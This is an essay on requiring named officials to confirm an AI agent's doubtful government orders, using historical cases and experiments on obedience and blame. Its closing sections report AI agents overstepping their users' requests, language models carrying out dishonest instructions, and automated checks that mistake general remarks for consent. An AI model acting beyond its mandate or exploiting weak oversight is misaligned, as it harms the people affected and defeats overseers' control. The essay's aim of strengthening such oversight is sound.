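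An AI agent can do a lot of damage in three days, so an emergency rule for agents should allow only steps that officials can reverse. For example, the agent could ask the charities' banks to preserve their records, but not send audit letters or freeze money.

Outside review can work despite secrecy. British commissioners routinely handle secret warrants, and the Treasury inspector general can already see confidential tax files. O'Keefe proposes a new office in Congress to examine AI systems, with security-cleared staff and secure computers for classified proposals. Each party would have its own staff, so that both would get advice they trusted.

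More importantly, the confirmer needs to be able to look beyond what the agency chooses to send. If the inspector general sees only the list and a one-line assurance from the deputy head, an independent signature will do little except make the order look respectable. The inspector general would need the data behind the list and the right to question whoever compiled it.

### Capturing the independent office

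A government that can't persuade an independent official may remove them. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. In September a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials who had sued. An agency could also wait until the post fell vacant and ask a compliant acting official to sign.

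Governments can weaken an office more quietly by cutting its budget. The Senate committee's draft relies on the Pentagon's office of operational testing to make sure autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. That would leave the office so short of staff that it would have to approve systems after a cursory look or delay them all.

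Judges are harder to remove. American police already need a judge's warrant for most searches of homes, and Congress could require something similar before an AI agent opens an audit from a hand-typed list. A court would only have to review the few lists that did not come from the ordinary selection system, so tax agencies could still open most audits without asking a judge, as they always have.

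An independent confirmer could also abuse the position. An inspector general who disliked the government might block lawful audits, and people who think elected officials should settle doubtful legal questions would find that no better than a veto by the AI. Their objection is a good reason to let the confirmer rule only on legality, in writing, and to give the agency a quick appeal. Britain has such a system for interception warrants. A commissioner who refuses a warrant must give written reasons, and the minister can then ask the chief commissioner to decide whether to approve it.

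### Two signatures that rely on each other

Suppose a careful reviewer catches 80 out of 100 unlawful orders. If a second reviewer is just as careful and works separately, only four of the 100 should get past both. If the second trusts the first, 20 still get through. If each relaxes because the other is there and catches only half, 25 get through even if they work separately, which is worse than having one careful reviewer. Psychologists have tested this risk in experiments on shared decisions.

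The deputy head might sign because they expect the inspector general to catch any legal problem, while the inspector general assumes the deputy head would not have sent a bad list. Both may also rely on the same summary from the agent, so an error in it would mislead them both. Two signatures would then impress a court more than one, even though nobody had examined the list.

A gate could reduce this risk by giving the two people different questions to answer. The deputy head would have to state who compiled the list and why each charity is on it. The inspector general would decide whether those reasons are lawful and check a few against the underlying records. If the list turned out to come from the White House, it would be clear who had made a false statement and who had failed to check it.

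## Whether having to sign stops unlawful orders

Suppose the deputy head knows that a political aide drew up the list of charities. If asked to sign for the audits, the deputy head might drop them, or might simply sign, and the audits would go ahead with better documentation. Governments have required signatures on important orders for centuries, so there is a fair amount of history to judge from.

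### What a countersignature does

Courts in most monarchies cannot try the monarch, but countersignature makes a minister answerable for each royal act. In Belgium, for example, Article 88 of the constitution makes the King's person inviolable and his ministers responsible. Under Article 106, no act of the King takes effect until a minister countersigns it and thereby takes responsibility for it. If a royal decree turns out to be unlawful, parliament can question the minister or force them out without removing the King.

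Two other articles limit the King's power to protect ministers. Under Article 102, no order from the King, spoken or written, can relieve a minister of responsibility. Article 111 lets the King pardon a convicted minister only if parliament asks him to.

Like Belgium's King, an AI agent can't be punished. A countersignature makes someone who can be punished responsible for the agent's acts. But modern Belgium offers little evidence about deterrence, because ministers normally write the decrees and the King signs what they propose. Seventeenth-century England offers better evidence, because kings there still gave their ministers orders that the ministers had reason to fear.

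### Danby's letter to Paris

In March 1678 Charles II was publicly preparing for war against France, and Parliament had just voted him money for it. On 25 March his chief minister, the Earl of Danby, wrote to Ralph Montagu, the English ambassador in Paris, with terms for peace instead. If Louis XIV accepted them, Charles expected six million livres a year for three years, because Parliament would be unwilling to give him money after he made peace with France. Danby wrote that he was acting on the king's command, and Charles added a note in his own hand approving the letter.

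Danby expected trouble if the letter came out. He told Montagu to keep the negotiation private "for fear of giving Offence at Home", and not to mention "a Syllable of the Money" to the secretary of state, who handled the official correspondence. Fear of Parliament made him secretive, but he still carried out the order and signed the letter.

The secret came out because Montagu turned against Danby. By December Montagu was a member of Parliament, and the French had promised him money for bringing Danby down. On 19 December the king ordered Montagu's papers seized, alleging that Montagu had held private talks with the pope's envoy. Montagu told the House of Commons that he had other papers elsewhere, and the House sent four members to fetch them. He picked out two of Danby's letters, and the Speaker read them aloud. Members voted 179 to 116 to decide at once whether to impeach Danby, then resolved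 that there were sufficient grounds. The copy of the March letter in the Commons journal ends with Danby's name and leaves out the king's note.

The king's order to Danby was doubtful rather than manifestly unlawful, since kings conducted foreign policy and the charge of treason was weak. But the king's approval did not help Danby, because in law the king could do no wrong, so the minister who had carried out the command had to answer for it.

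Charles tried to save Danby by dissolving Parliament, and on 1 March 1679 he pardoned him for everything he had done up to 27 February. Danby had asked the Lord Chancellor to handle the pardon as privately as possible, and said he would use it only if false witnesses appeared against him. The new Parliament resumed the impeachment and sent him to the Tower of London. On 25 April he pleaded the pardon in writing before the House of Lords. Three days later a committee of the House of Commons reported that it could find no precedent for pardoning anyone during an impeachment, and on 5 May the Commons resolved that the pardon was illegal and void. The Lords never settled the question, because Charles dissolved this Parliament too. Danby stayed in the Tower for almost five years without a trial.

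The king's written approval therefore did little to protect Danby, who had signed the letter. It is less clear that his example deterred anyone. One member had argued in debate that ministers ought to be afraid of the House, and that if Danby went unpunished there might be another like him in three years. In March 1681, three years after Danby's letter, Charles made another bargain for French money, this time by word of mouth with the French ambassador.

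### The signing clause of 1701

Twenty years later Parliament tried to make royal advisers sign. William III had negotiated treaties to divide up the Spanish empire without consulting his cabinet. When the Commons looked for someone to blame, they could prove the involvement of only two ministers, the Earl of Portland and Lord Somers, the Lord Chancellor, who was in charge of the great seal. By then a small, informal cabinet had taken over most business from the privy council, the king's official body of advisers. The cabinet had no legal existence, so a minister could urge a policy there without leaving any evidence.

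The Act of Settlement of 1701 gave the succession to the house of Hanover. It provided that, once the new family took the throne, the privy council would again have to handle the business that properly belonged to it, and every councillor who advised and agreed to a resolution would have to sign it. The act also barred anyone from pleading a royal pardon against an impeachment, as Danby had done.

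Parliament repealed the signing clause in 1706, eight years before the first Hanoverian king arrived, but kept the pardon clause. The reasons for the repeal are uncertain. There were practical objections, because the privy council had become too large to govern quickly or keep secrets. Ministers may also have wanted to avoid such definite responsibility. If so, this is some evidence that signing frightens people, but it doesn't show which decisions they would have dropped. A minister who had to sign all advice might have stopped giving good advice as well as bad.

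The clause would have covered people whom an ordinary named sign-off misses. If only the chief counsel has to sign for the audits, the person who wanted them can remain unnamed, as William's other advisers did. A gate could require a signature from everyone who recommended the list. Legislators who write such a rule should expect the people it covers to lobby against it.

### Wiretaps and the identifiable person

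American wiretap law requires sign-off by a named official, and courts have tested that requirement. In 1968 Congress banned most wiretapping and let federal investigators do it only with a judge's order. The Attorney General, or an assistant attorney general he had specially designated, had to approve each application before it went to a judge. Both the application and the order had to name the approving official.

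The Senate committee behind the law argued that if abuses occurred, "the lines of responsibility lead to an identifiable person", and that this alone should go a long way towards guaranteeing that there would be none. Justice William Douglas later quoted the committee's report in the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Chavez* (1974). Robert Blakey, a law professor who helped draft the law, made a similar argument about state prosecutors. He wanted someone involved who was accountable to voters, because the remedies against the police themselves were limited.

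By 1970, an official's name on a wiretap application did not necessarily mean he had read it. That October, a federal prosecutor in Maryland wanted to tap the telephone of a suspected drug dealer called Giordano while the Attorney General, John Mitchell, was away. Justice Byron White's opinion in *United States v. Giordano* recounts that Mitchell's executive assistant decided from earlier cases that Mitchell would have approved, and had someone put Mitchell's initials on a memo. The memo went to Will Wilson, an assistant attorney general, whose name appeared on the application. Someone in Wilson's office signed for him, and the judge relied on the papers although neither Mitchell nor Wilson had reviewed the request.

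In May 1974 the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that only the officials named in the law could approve a wiretap application, so prosecutors could not use what the investigators had heard. By five votes to four, the court also excluded the evidence from an extension that Mitchell had approved himself, because that evidence derived from the first wiretap.

*Chavez*, decided the same day, included a wiretap that Mitchell had personally approved, though the papers named Wilson as the approving official. The majority let prosecutors use the evidence, again by five votes to four. White reasoned that the right official had approved the wiretap, and that the judge would hardly have hesitated more if the papers had named Mitchell instead of his subordinate.

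Douglas dissented, pointing out that Mitchell had taken responsibility only about a year later. By then Mitchell risked nothing, because the wiretap had proved productive and its target was an alleged drug trafficker. If the wiretap had been an embarrassment, he could have kept quiet and left Wilson as the official named in the papers. Douglas thought the rule made officials careful only if it fixed their responsibility before they knew how the wiretap would turn out.

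Douglas has the better argument on deterrence. White was mainly deciding whether to throw out evidence, and a wrong name on a form is a poor reason to free a drug trafficker when the official did his duty. But the deputy head will weigh the risk of the audits before they begin, and that risk is much smaller if people can decide afterwards who approved them.

Unauthorised approvals affected 60 cases with 626 defendants, and wrong names affected another 99 cases with 807 defendants. Federal wiretaps under the law rose from 34 in 1969 to 238 in 1971. Most of these may have been proper, and the figures don't show how many requests Mitchell turned down, so they can't prove that the sign-off failed to deter improper requests. They do show how quickly a busy department can come to treat an official's personal duty to approve requests as routine paperwork.

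The risk of losing cases did change the department's practice. In spring 1972, while defendants were challenging the wiretaps in court, the department rewrote its forms to show who had actually approved each one. A legislature could give a confirmation requirement similar force by making an audit void unless the named official had personally approved it. An agency that let a clerk sign would lose any tax recovered through the audit.

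### Hoover and the Huston Plan

In June 1970 President Nixon, worried about protests against the Vietnam War, asked the intelligence agencies how they could find out more about the protesters. The heads of four agencies signed a report listing options, some of them illegal. FBI director J. Edgar Hoover signed it but added footnotes objecting to several of the options. Tom Charles Huston, a young White House aide, then recommended some of the most extreme options, including opening Americans' international mail and breaking into dissenters' homes.

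According to the Senate Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), Nixon's chief of staff wrote to Huston on 14 July that the president had approved his recommendations. On 23 July Huston sent instructions to the agencies, invoking the president's authority. The people who would have to carry out the burglaries had a memo from an aide but no presidential signature.

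Hoover had allowed illegal break-ins for years before he cut back on them in the mid-1960s, so he was probably less worried about the law than about who would take the blame. He went to Mitchell, who had not heard of the plan. Hoover wrote that the FBI would carry out the instructions if Mitchell directed it to, but would ask for his specific authorisation in individual cases, which meant Mitchell would have had to put his name to each burglary. Mitchell took the matter to Nixon, and on 27 July the White House recalled the instructions. The Church Committee attributed the reversal to the insistence of Hoover and Mitchell.

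Hoover's response is about as close a precedent as supporters of confirmation gates could ask for. He stated his objection, offered to obey and asked a named official to approve each act, and the order was withdrawn within four days. But Hoover also had great power of his own. Nixon later wrote that his decision would have mattered little if Hoover did not want to cooperate, and that there was even a remote possibility that Hoover would resign in protest. An AI agent could have sent Mitchell the same memo, but Nixon would have had no reason to fear that it would resign.

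The recall also stopped less than it seemed to. In their report, the agencies had asked the president to approve opening Americans' mail without telling him that the CIA was already doing it, and the CIA continued after the recall. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, kept adding Americans to a watch list, and the number of Americans on it peaked in 1973. The FBI began to recruit younger informants on campuses, which was one of the plan's aims. In March 1971 the heads of the CIA and the NSA were still pressing Mitchell to relax the remaining restrictions.

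Written approval did not prevent abuses in US domestic intelligence. The Church Committee found that, with few exceptions, officials inside the agencies had properly authorised the work it reviewed, and that the FBI put virtually everything in writing. COINTELPRO, the FBI's secret programme to disrupt political groups, ran for 15 years on written approvals. FBI director J. Edgar Hoover was willing to sign as long as he expected only colleagues to read the files. He ended the programme in April 1971, a few weeks after burglars stole files from a small FBI office in Pennsylvania and sent them to newspapers.

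### The hospital visit of March 2004

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to collect some communications without the court orders that the law normally required. He renewed the authorisation roughly every 45 days, and the Attorney General usually signed to certify its form and legality.

Early in 2004 Jack Goldsmith, who by then headed the Office of Legal Counsel, concluded that part of the programme lacked a sound legal basis. The main problem was the bulk collection of data about internet messages, such as who had written to whom. The Attorney General, John Ashcroft, was in intensive care, and his deputy, James Comey, who was acting in his place, refused to sign.

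On the evening of 10 March, the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, and the president's chief of staff, Andrew Card, went to the hospital to ask Ashcroft to sign instead. Comey arrived before them. Ashcroft told Gonzales and Card that he shared the department's objections and that in any case Comey was the acting Attorney General. The next day Bush renewed the programme with Gonzales's signature in place of the Attorney General's, and the NSA kept running it.

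Comey, the FBI director Robert Mueller and several others then prepared to resign. Bush met Comey and Mueller on 12 March and agreed to make changes. He later wrote that he had thought of the resignations that damaged Nixon in 1973. The bulk collection of internet data stopped later that month. It resumed in July under an order from the secret court that oversees intelligence surveillance.

The refusal to sign forced the White House to look at the legal problem and eventually to bring part of the programme before a judge. But the refusal alone did not stop the surveillance, because Gonzales was willing to sign. Bush gave way when he faced resignations that the public would have noticed in an election year.

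In *Giordano* and the other wiretap cases, a statute named the officials who had to approve, so approval by anyone else was invalid in court. No statute required the Attorney General's signature on Bush's authorisation, and the White House, which had drawn up the form, could change the name under the signature line.

### Whether the signer can be punished

Signing is most likely to deter people who could lose their liberty or their job over it. Danby lost both, but most officials in the later cases did not. American presidents now face much less risk. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that a former president has absolute immunity from prosecution for using the core powers that the Constitution gives to the president alone, and at least presumptive immunity for all other official acts. Courts may not consider the president's motives when deciding whether an act was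 official.

The ban on examining motives matters a great deal for the charities, because the audits would be illegal mainly because of their motive. A president who ordered them could argue that directing a federal agency is an official act. A prosecutor who charged that president under section 7217 with requesting an audit would now probably have to overcome the presumption of immunity before a jury heard about the request. If the gate named the president as confirmer, signing would carry political risk but very little legal risk.

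The ruling does not protect subordinates. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan cite Goldsmith's view that the threat of criminal punishment for subordinates is a very powerful check on the executive branch. Replacing those subordinates with AI agents removes most of the people who face that threat. The official who confirms an order may then be the only one left who faces it, so it makes sense to choose someone below the president.

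A president can still protect that person with a pardon, which can cover any federal crime already committed, even before prosecutors bring charges. On Christmas Eve 1992, President George H. W. Bush pardoned six officials over the Iran–Contra affair, in which the Reagan administration had secretly sold weapons to Iran and used some of the profits to support rebels in Nicaragua. One of the six, former defense secretary Caspar Weinberger, was due to stand trial in less than two weeks.

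Presidents cannot pardon crimes in advance, so an official who confirms an unlawful order has to trust an informal promise of a pardon. A pardon also does not cover state crimes or block an impeachment. Congress could attach other penalties to a false or unlawful confirmation, such as civil damages payable to the charities, which may make an official hesitate even if prison is unlikely.

### Whether anyone will see it, and who else could sign

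Punishment depends on someone finding the signature. Hoover's willingness to approve COINTELPRO shows that an official may worry little about an internal file. The 2004 dispute also came out slowly. Newspapers revealed the surveillance in December 2005 and the hospital visit a few weeks later. The public got no detailed account of the visit until Comey described it to a Senate committee in May 2007. By then Bush had won his second term and Gonzales had become Attorney General. Gonzales resigned a few months later, in part because senators did not believe his testimony about the dispute.

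Officials can also destroy the record. In December 1985 President Reagan signed a document that retroactively approved the CIA's part in shipping missiles to Iran. Less than a year later, as the affair became public, his national security adviser, John Poindexter, tore up the signed copy because he thought it would embarrass the president. If a copy had gone automatically to an auditor or inspector general outside the agency, the record would have survived. Reagan would also have known before he signed that an outsider was going to read the document.

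The other weakness of the 2004 refusal was that a stand-in could sign instead. Someone will always have to stand in for a confirmer who is ill or abroad, and Comey's example suggests that a stand-in may refuse as firmly as the usual confirmer. The danger comes from letting the person who wants the order choose the stand-in. A law could fix the line of succession beforehand and require the agent to reject everyone else's signature. It could also require the agent to show each new confirmer any earlier refusal, so that nobody could sign without knowing about it.

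The president may also be able to replace an official who refuses to sign. If a president dismisses a chief counsel for refusing to approve the audits, the next one will know that the job requires approving them. In 1973 Nixon lost his Attorney General and the deputy before he found an official willing to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The prosecutor was dismissed that night, but the public reaction was so strong that Nixon soon had to accept a new one. Having to dismiss officials deters a president only if people hear about it and care.

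### Orders by word of mouth

A rule requiring signatures does nothing if officials can give the order orally, as Charles II discovered in 1681. American law on covert action has gradually closed this gap. From 1974 the president had to approve each CIA covert operation personally and report it to Congress, but the law did not clearly require written approval. Congress tightened the rules after Iran–Contra. Since 1991 the president has had to approve each operation in writing or, in an emergency, put the approval in writing within 48 hours, and cannot approve an operation after it has happened. No approval can authorise a breach of the Constitution or a federal statute.

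A clerk may act on a spoken order that nobody records, but an AI agent can keep an exact copy of every instruction it receives, including spoken ones. The deputy head could try to bypass the agent by telephoning a human auditor, but the auditor can refuse, or may later have to testify about the call. If the agency has few human auditors left, the deputy head might instead ask a technician to change the agent's selection rules so that they pick out the same charities. The confirmation requirement would have to apply to such changes as well as to direct orders.

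### The orders nobody gave

In all these cases, somebody eventually produced the documents, usually after a scandal or a lawsuit. If an official drops an unlawful order as soon as a subordinate asks for a signature, historians have no record to find. The Huston Plan is a partial exception, because the president had approved it before Hoover and Mitchell objected.

Archives of signed orders do not show how many unlawful orders a signing requirement prevented. Suppose that officials in one government think of 100 unlawful orders, drop 70 when they learn that they will have to sign, and sign the other 30. In a second government, officials also sign 30 but give the other 70 by telephone. Both archives will contain 30 signed unlawful orders, although the requirement stopped 70 orders in the first government and none in the second. Britain's published ministerial directions have a similar gap,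 since they do not include the proposals that ministers abandoned when an accounting officer warned them.

The bias therefore works against supporters of gates, but they can't assume that the missing orders would prove them right. Some of the orders that officials dropped would have been lawful. A cautious deputy head might abandon a sound audit of a charity with powerful friends because a signature would make the decision look personal.

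Once AI agents handle this work, governments could partly measure whether requiring a signature stops unlawful orders. If an agent kept a record of the orders that officials withdrew after it asked for confirmation, an auditor could count them and check whether the charities named in them later received audit letters by another route. If they did, the request for a signature had only moved the order elsewhere.

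## Whether people check what they confirm and feel responsible for it

Having to sign may well frighten a deputy head who knows that the list of charities is political. It is less likely to frighten the head of the agency, who has never heard of the list and might sign between meetings without reading what the agent wrote. The charities would then be no better protected than if the head were dishonest. A confirmation gate therefore also depends on whether people read what they approve and feel responsible for the result. Researchers have run experiments on this since the 1960s, though mostly with nurses, students and software users rather than officials.

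### A promise to sign later

In a study published in 1966, a colleague of Charles Hofling telephoned 22 hospital nurses on night duty and introduced himself as Dr Smith from the psychiatry department, whom none of them had met. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, he told each nurse to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten, twice the daily maximum on the label. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the authorisation when he reached the ward in about ten minutes. Hospital rules barred nurses from giving medicine on a telephone order, and the drug was not on the ward's stock list. Even so, 21 of the 22 set out to give the drug, which was in fact a harmless placebo, before a hidden observer stopped them.

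The hospital already had something like the mildest form of confirmation requirement, but a promise to sign later was enough to get around it. The nurses said afterwards that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed if a nurse refused. About half of those who obeyed had not noticed that the dose was too high, and the rest had noticed but assumed a doctor's dose must be safe.

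An AI agent that needs an actual signature would not give in to an annoyed doctor. But some rules, such as those for British ministerial directions and American covert operations, sometimes let people act before signing. If an agent accepted a promise from the deputy head to sign later, the audit letters could go out before anyone noticed that the written order had never arrived.

Hofling's study tested the nurses who received an order, not the people who sign orders. Dr Smith was a role played for the experiment, so the study can't show whether a real doctor would have spotted the mistake if they had to write down "20 mg" first. The study was also small and had no comparison condition, such as nurses receiving the same order in writing.

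When the researchers described the same call to 33 other nurses and student nurses, 31 said they would refuse. This group came from a different hospital and was mostly students, so the gap between 31 refusals out of 33 and one out of 22 is only a rough measure of how far people's predictions differ from their behavior. The gap is still a good reason not to rely on an agency head's assurance that they would read every query carefully.

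### Nurses who could ask a colleague

In 1977 Rank and Jacobson tested 18 nurses with a similar call under more ordinary conditions. The caller used the name of a real doctor at the hospital, the drug was Valium, which the nurses knew, and they were free to talk to colleagues. Only two nurses prepared to give the overdose.

JoVE's *Obedience* attributes the nurses' refusals in Rank and Jacobson's study to the chance to discuss the decision with others. That may be right, but the study changed three things at once, and the nurses' knowledge of what too much Valium does to a patient could explain the result equally well. Either explanation would matter for a confirmation requirement. A chief counsel who knows charity law and can call a colleague is much like Rank and Jacobson's nurses, while a deputy who is standing in for the week and has never seen such a query is closer to Hofling's.

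Having colleagues in the room does not always prevent mistakes. Simply Psychology describes a 2020 study by Delaloye and colleagues in which 48 hospital teams treated a simulated child whose heart was failing. An actor playing a senior doctor ordered the wrong drug, and 24 teams followed the order. Teams were more likely to follow it when their members challenged each other poorly and when the actor behaved more hierarchically. In a 2022 study by Violato and colleagues, 59 students watched an actor playing a senior anaesthetist persist with a failing procedure, and 21 never directly challenged him. Students under a heavier mental load challenged him more often, which suggests that busy people do not always defer.

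In *Silence That Can Be Dangerous*, healthcare staff read written scenarios and said how they would respond. They said they would be less willing to correct a senior doctor signing a wrong medication order when several colleagues were present, and more willing when the drug was a high-risk one. Like the answers to Hofling's questionnaire, these are stated intentions and may not match what people would actually do. But they suggest that a senior auditor who has to contradict the deputy head should be able to do it in writing rather than in a meeting.

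### Whether feeling responsible makes people check

For *When Nurses Obey or Defy Inappropriate Physician Orders*, Krackow and Blass (1995) sent 500 nurses questionnaires asking them to recall the last time they had carried out or refused an order they thought might harm a patient. Those who obeyed and those who refused did not differ significantly in background or in the circumstances they described, but they did differ in whom they held responsible for the possible harm. According to JoVE, the nurses who refused felt more personal responsibility.

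This is what supporters of named sign-off would hope to find, but the nurses answered from memory. Someone who regrets giving a dose has a motive to decide later that the doctor was responsible, so the feeling may have come after the act. Most of the students in *A multi-method exploratory study of health professional students’ experiences with compliance behaviours* also said they had followed an authority's instructions partly because they did not believe anyone would hold them personally responsible. They too were recalling their own motives.

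*A grounded theory of the implementation of medical orders by clinical nurses*, which draws on interviews, reports that nurses who feared legal trouble double-checked doctors' orders, often in pairs. On busy wards they sometimes skipped the check and followed routine instead. They also kept careful records to protect themselves from prosecution. When they had carried out an order wrongly, they tended to hide the mistake and write the record as if they had carried out the order in full.

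Liability made these nurses check, at least when they had time, but it also gave them a reason to produce reassuring paperwork. The head of the tax agency could respond to a confirmation requirement in either way. He or she might ring the deputy and ask where the list came from, or might have an assistant draft three paragraphs of reasons and sign them without reading them. The file with the unread reasons could easily look better to an auditor than the file left by the phone call.

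### Who takes the blame for a delegated decision

Responsibility also depends on whom other people blame. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested this with students in Zurich who played for real money in groups of four. The first player could split 20 points equally, with five for each player, or unfairly, with nine each for the first two players and one each for the last two. The first player could instead make the second player choose. Afterwards, one of the last two players could pay a point to take up to seven points from the others.

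When first players chose the unfair split themselves, they lost 4.27 points on average. When they delegated and the second player chose the unfair split, the first player lost 1.31 points and the second player lost 3.96. The first players seem to have expected this, since 17% of them delegated without punishment and 56% with it. In a ten-round version, delegation rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second, and the punishers never learned to blame the first player more.

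At the tax agency, the deputy head would be the first player and the head of the agency the second. If the head confirms the audits and they turn into a scandal, most of the blame will probably fall on the head. That gives the head a reason to check them carefully, but it also makes sending up a bad list safer for the deputy than dropping it.

The same experiment offers supporters of gates some encouragement, because the threat of punishment roughly halved unfair outcomes and worked about as well when the first player could shift the blame by delegating. When the first player had to decide, 65% of groups ended up with the unfair split without punishment and 38% with it. When delegation was possible, the figures were 80% and 39%. However, the second player in the Zurich game knew exactly what each choice would do, unlike an agency head who sees only a summary, and the punishers knew who had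 decided.

In another version, the first player could delegate to a computerised die that chose the unfair split 40% of the time. First players who did this and got the unfair result lost 2.98 points, while those who chose it directly lost 4.64. Delegating to the die therefore shifted some of the blame, though much less than delegating to a person did. People might blame an AI agent more readily than a die because it can give reasons, and officials who let an agent decide might then be blamed less.

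Having someone else announce a decision seems to be a much less effective way to avoid blame. In an experiment in Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting Blame?*, either the decision-maker or a spokesperson told recipients about an unfair split. When blame could be shifted, recipients punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily if the spokesperson delivered the news. An agency head should not expect to escape blame by having a press officer explain the audits.

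### Dishonest instructions to people and machines

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in Nature in 2025, Nils Köbis and colleagues studied people who gave instructions to a machine. Participants earned more by reporting higher die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, about 75% when they had to write explicit rules for the machine, and only 12% to 16% when they just told it how far to favour profit over accuracy.

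People seem to find it easier to ask for cheating when they don't have to spell it out. An order to "look into these charities" is similarly easy to give because it leaves the purpose unstated. Requiring the deputy head to write down who compiled the list and why each charity was on it would make the order somewhat less comfortable to give. This is only an inference from the difference between vague goals and explicit rules, though, because none of the participants faced an agent that questioned the order.

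The researchers also had people write instructions in ordinary language, some to human agents and some to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. People did not consistently ask the models to cheat more than they asked humans to, but the models were far more likely than the humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Warnings written for the specific task reduced this but usually did not eliminate it. The models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The result still supports the concern that replacing clerks with AI agents removes people who would have refused.

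### Two officials and one bribe

Many anti-corruption guides recommend a two-person rule, or "four-eyes principle". *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested it on 192 people in Munich with a bribery game. A briber could send an official up to 12 units of play money, and the official would receive three times that amount. An official who accepted could do the briber a favour, at a small cost to the official and a large cost to the public. In some sessions, the cost to the public came out of a real donation to Doctors without Borders.

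In half the treatments, two officials decided together. If they disagreed twice, they could exchange typed messages for a minute, and if they still disagreed, the honest choice took effect, so either official could stop the deal. Corrupt deals went through 25% of the time with one official, 47% with two who each received the full bribe, and 42% with two who had to split it. A second official should have made corrupt deals rarer if the two had decided independently. Schikora read the messages and concluded that arguments about profit crowded out concern for the public.

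Bühren, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, compared China and Germany and also found more corruption when groups decided than when individuals did, among both bribers and the people they bribed. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, put the second person on the briber's side instead. This made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated.

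Schikora's officials both profited from the favour and stayed together for ten rounds, so they had time to learn that cooperating with the briber was profitable. The deputy head and a loyal colleague who both want to please the government would be in a similar position, but an inspector general who gains nothing from the audits would not. The experiment is therefore good evidence against choosing a second signer who shares the first one's interests, but it provides little evidence about an independent one. It also doesn't test whether each signer checks less carefully because the other is there, since Schikora's officials knew what they were approving.

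### What people approve when an agent keeps asking

Inattention is clearer among people who supervise AI agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users for permission before running most commands. Anthropic has since replaced these requests by default with an automated check that blocks dangerous commands, and explained why in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

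Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary permission request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped it. An automated check stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. It missed only six that testers stopped. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests.

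Real users approve 97% of such requests. This alone is weak evidence that they don't check, since most commands are harmless and deserve approval. Stronger evidence is that 62% of users have at some point switched off the requests or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, which are instructions typed directly to the computer. Researchers call this approval fatigue. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for a whole piece of work.

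This is the company's study of its own product, and it supported a change that also lets the product run longer without interruption. The testers had no project of their own to protect, and approving the command did no harm. Some evidence from actual use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

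A second AI used in place of the human confirmer can mistake a general remark for consent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an AI check on its coding agent missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. Likewise, a deputy head who replies "fine, get on with the charity work" has not confirmed that forty audits are legal.

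Anthropic said the automated check was no substitute for careful human review where the stakes are high. A committee of MPs also can't summon an automated check, however good it becomes. Such a check could help an agent notice a doubtful order or flag a reply that doesn't answer the question, with a person still signing the confirmation.

### Fewer questions and more approvals

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that asking for approval less often is enough to remedy approval fatigue. In the study, 113 people who did not work in software supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and spending. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

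One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user, including all seven that went too far. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

| Who decided | Requests each user saw, on average | Excessive actions approved when the user was asked | Excessive actions stopped in total |
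|---|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 18 | 40% | 60% |
| A model, then the user | 10 | 46% | 54% |
| The user's own rules, then the user | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

The third group saw far fewer requests than the first and approved a larger share of the bad ones. Users had personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. Some approved actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take. In all three groups, people reported feeling firmly in control.

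Yan can't say why the third group was more lenient. Its members saw only the requests that their own rules had sent back to them, which makes the comparison imperfect. Yan also added people to this group after the original random assignment, although the first participants alone gave a similar result. Some of the excess was also mild. For example, everyone in the third group whom the assistant asked let it call the airport to confirm a flight, and most people probably would. No real money or messages were at risk, and the difference between 18 requests and 11 in about ten minutes is weak evidence of how people would handle one request a month.

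The study's most useful finding for legislators is that people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they wrote. This was a poor choice for private information, because none of the day's real tasks required the assistant to read any. A rule of "never" would not have blocked any of those tasks, yet only ten of the 35 users chose it. An "ask" rule leaves the decision open until someone answers. If a class of orders has no lawful use, such as a White House request to audit a named taxpayer, a ban will stop more of them than a confirmation requirement.

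### How far this carries over to officials

No published study appears to have tested officials who confirm doubtful orders to an AI, so everything here involves some extrapolation. A query about the charities would be more like one of Claude Code's plans than one of its routine requests, because it would come rarely, run to about a page and concern a whole course of action. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people do engage with requests of this kind. But users may reject a plan because they would rather do the work another way, not because they have noticed something dangerous in it.

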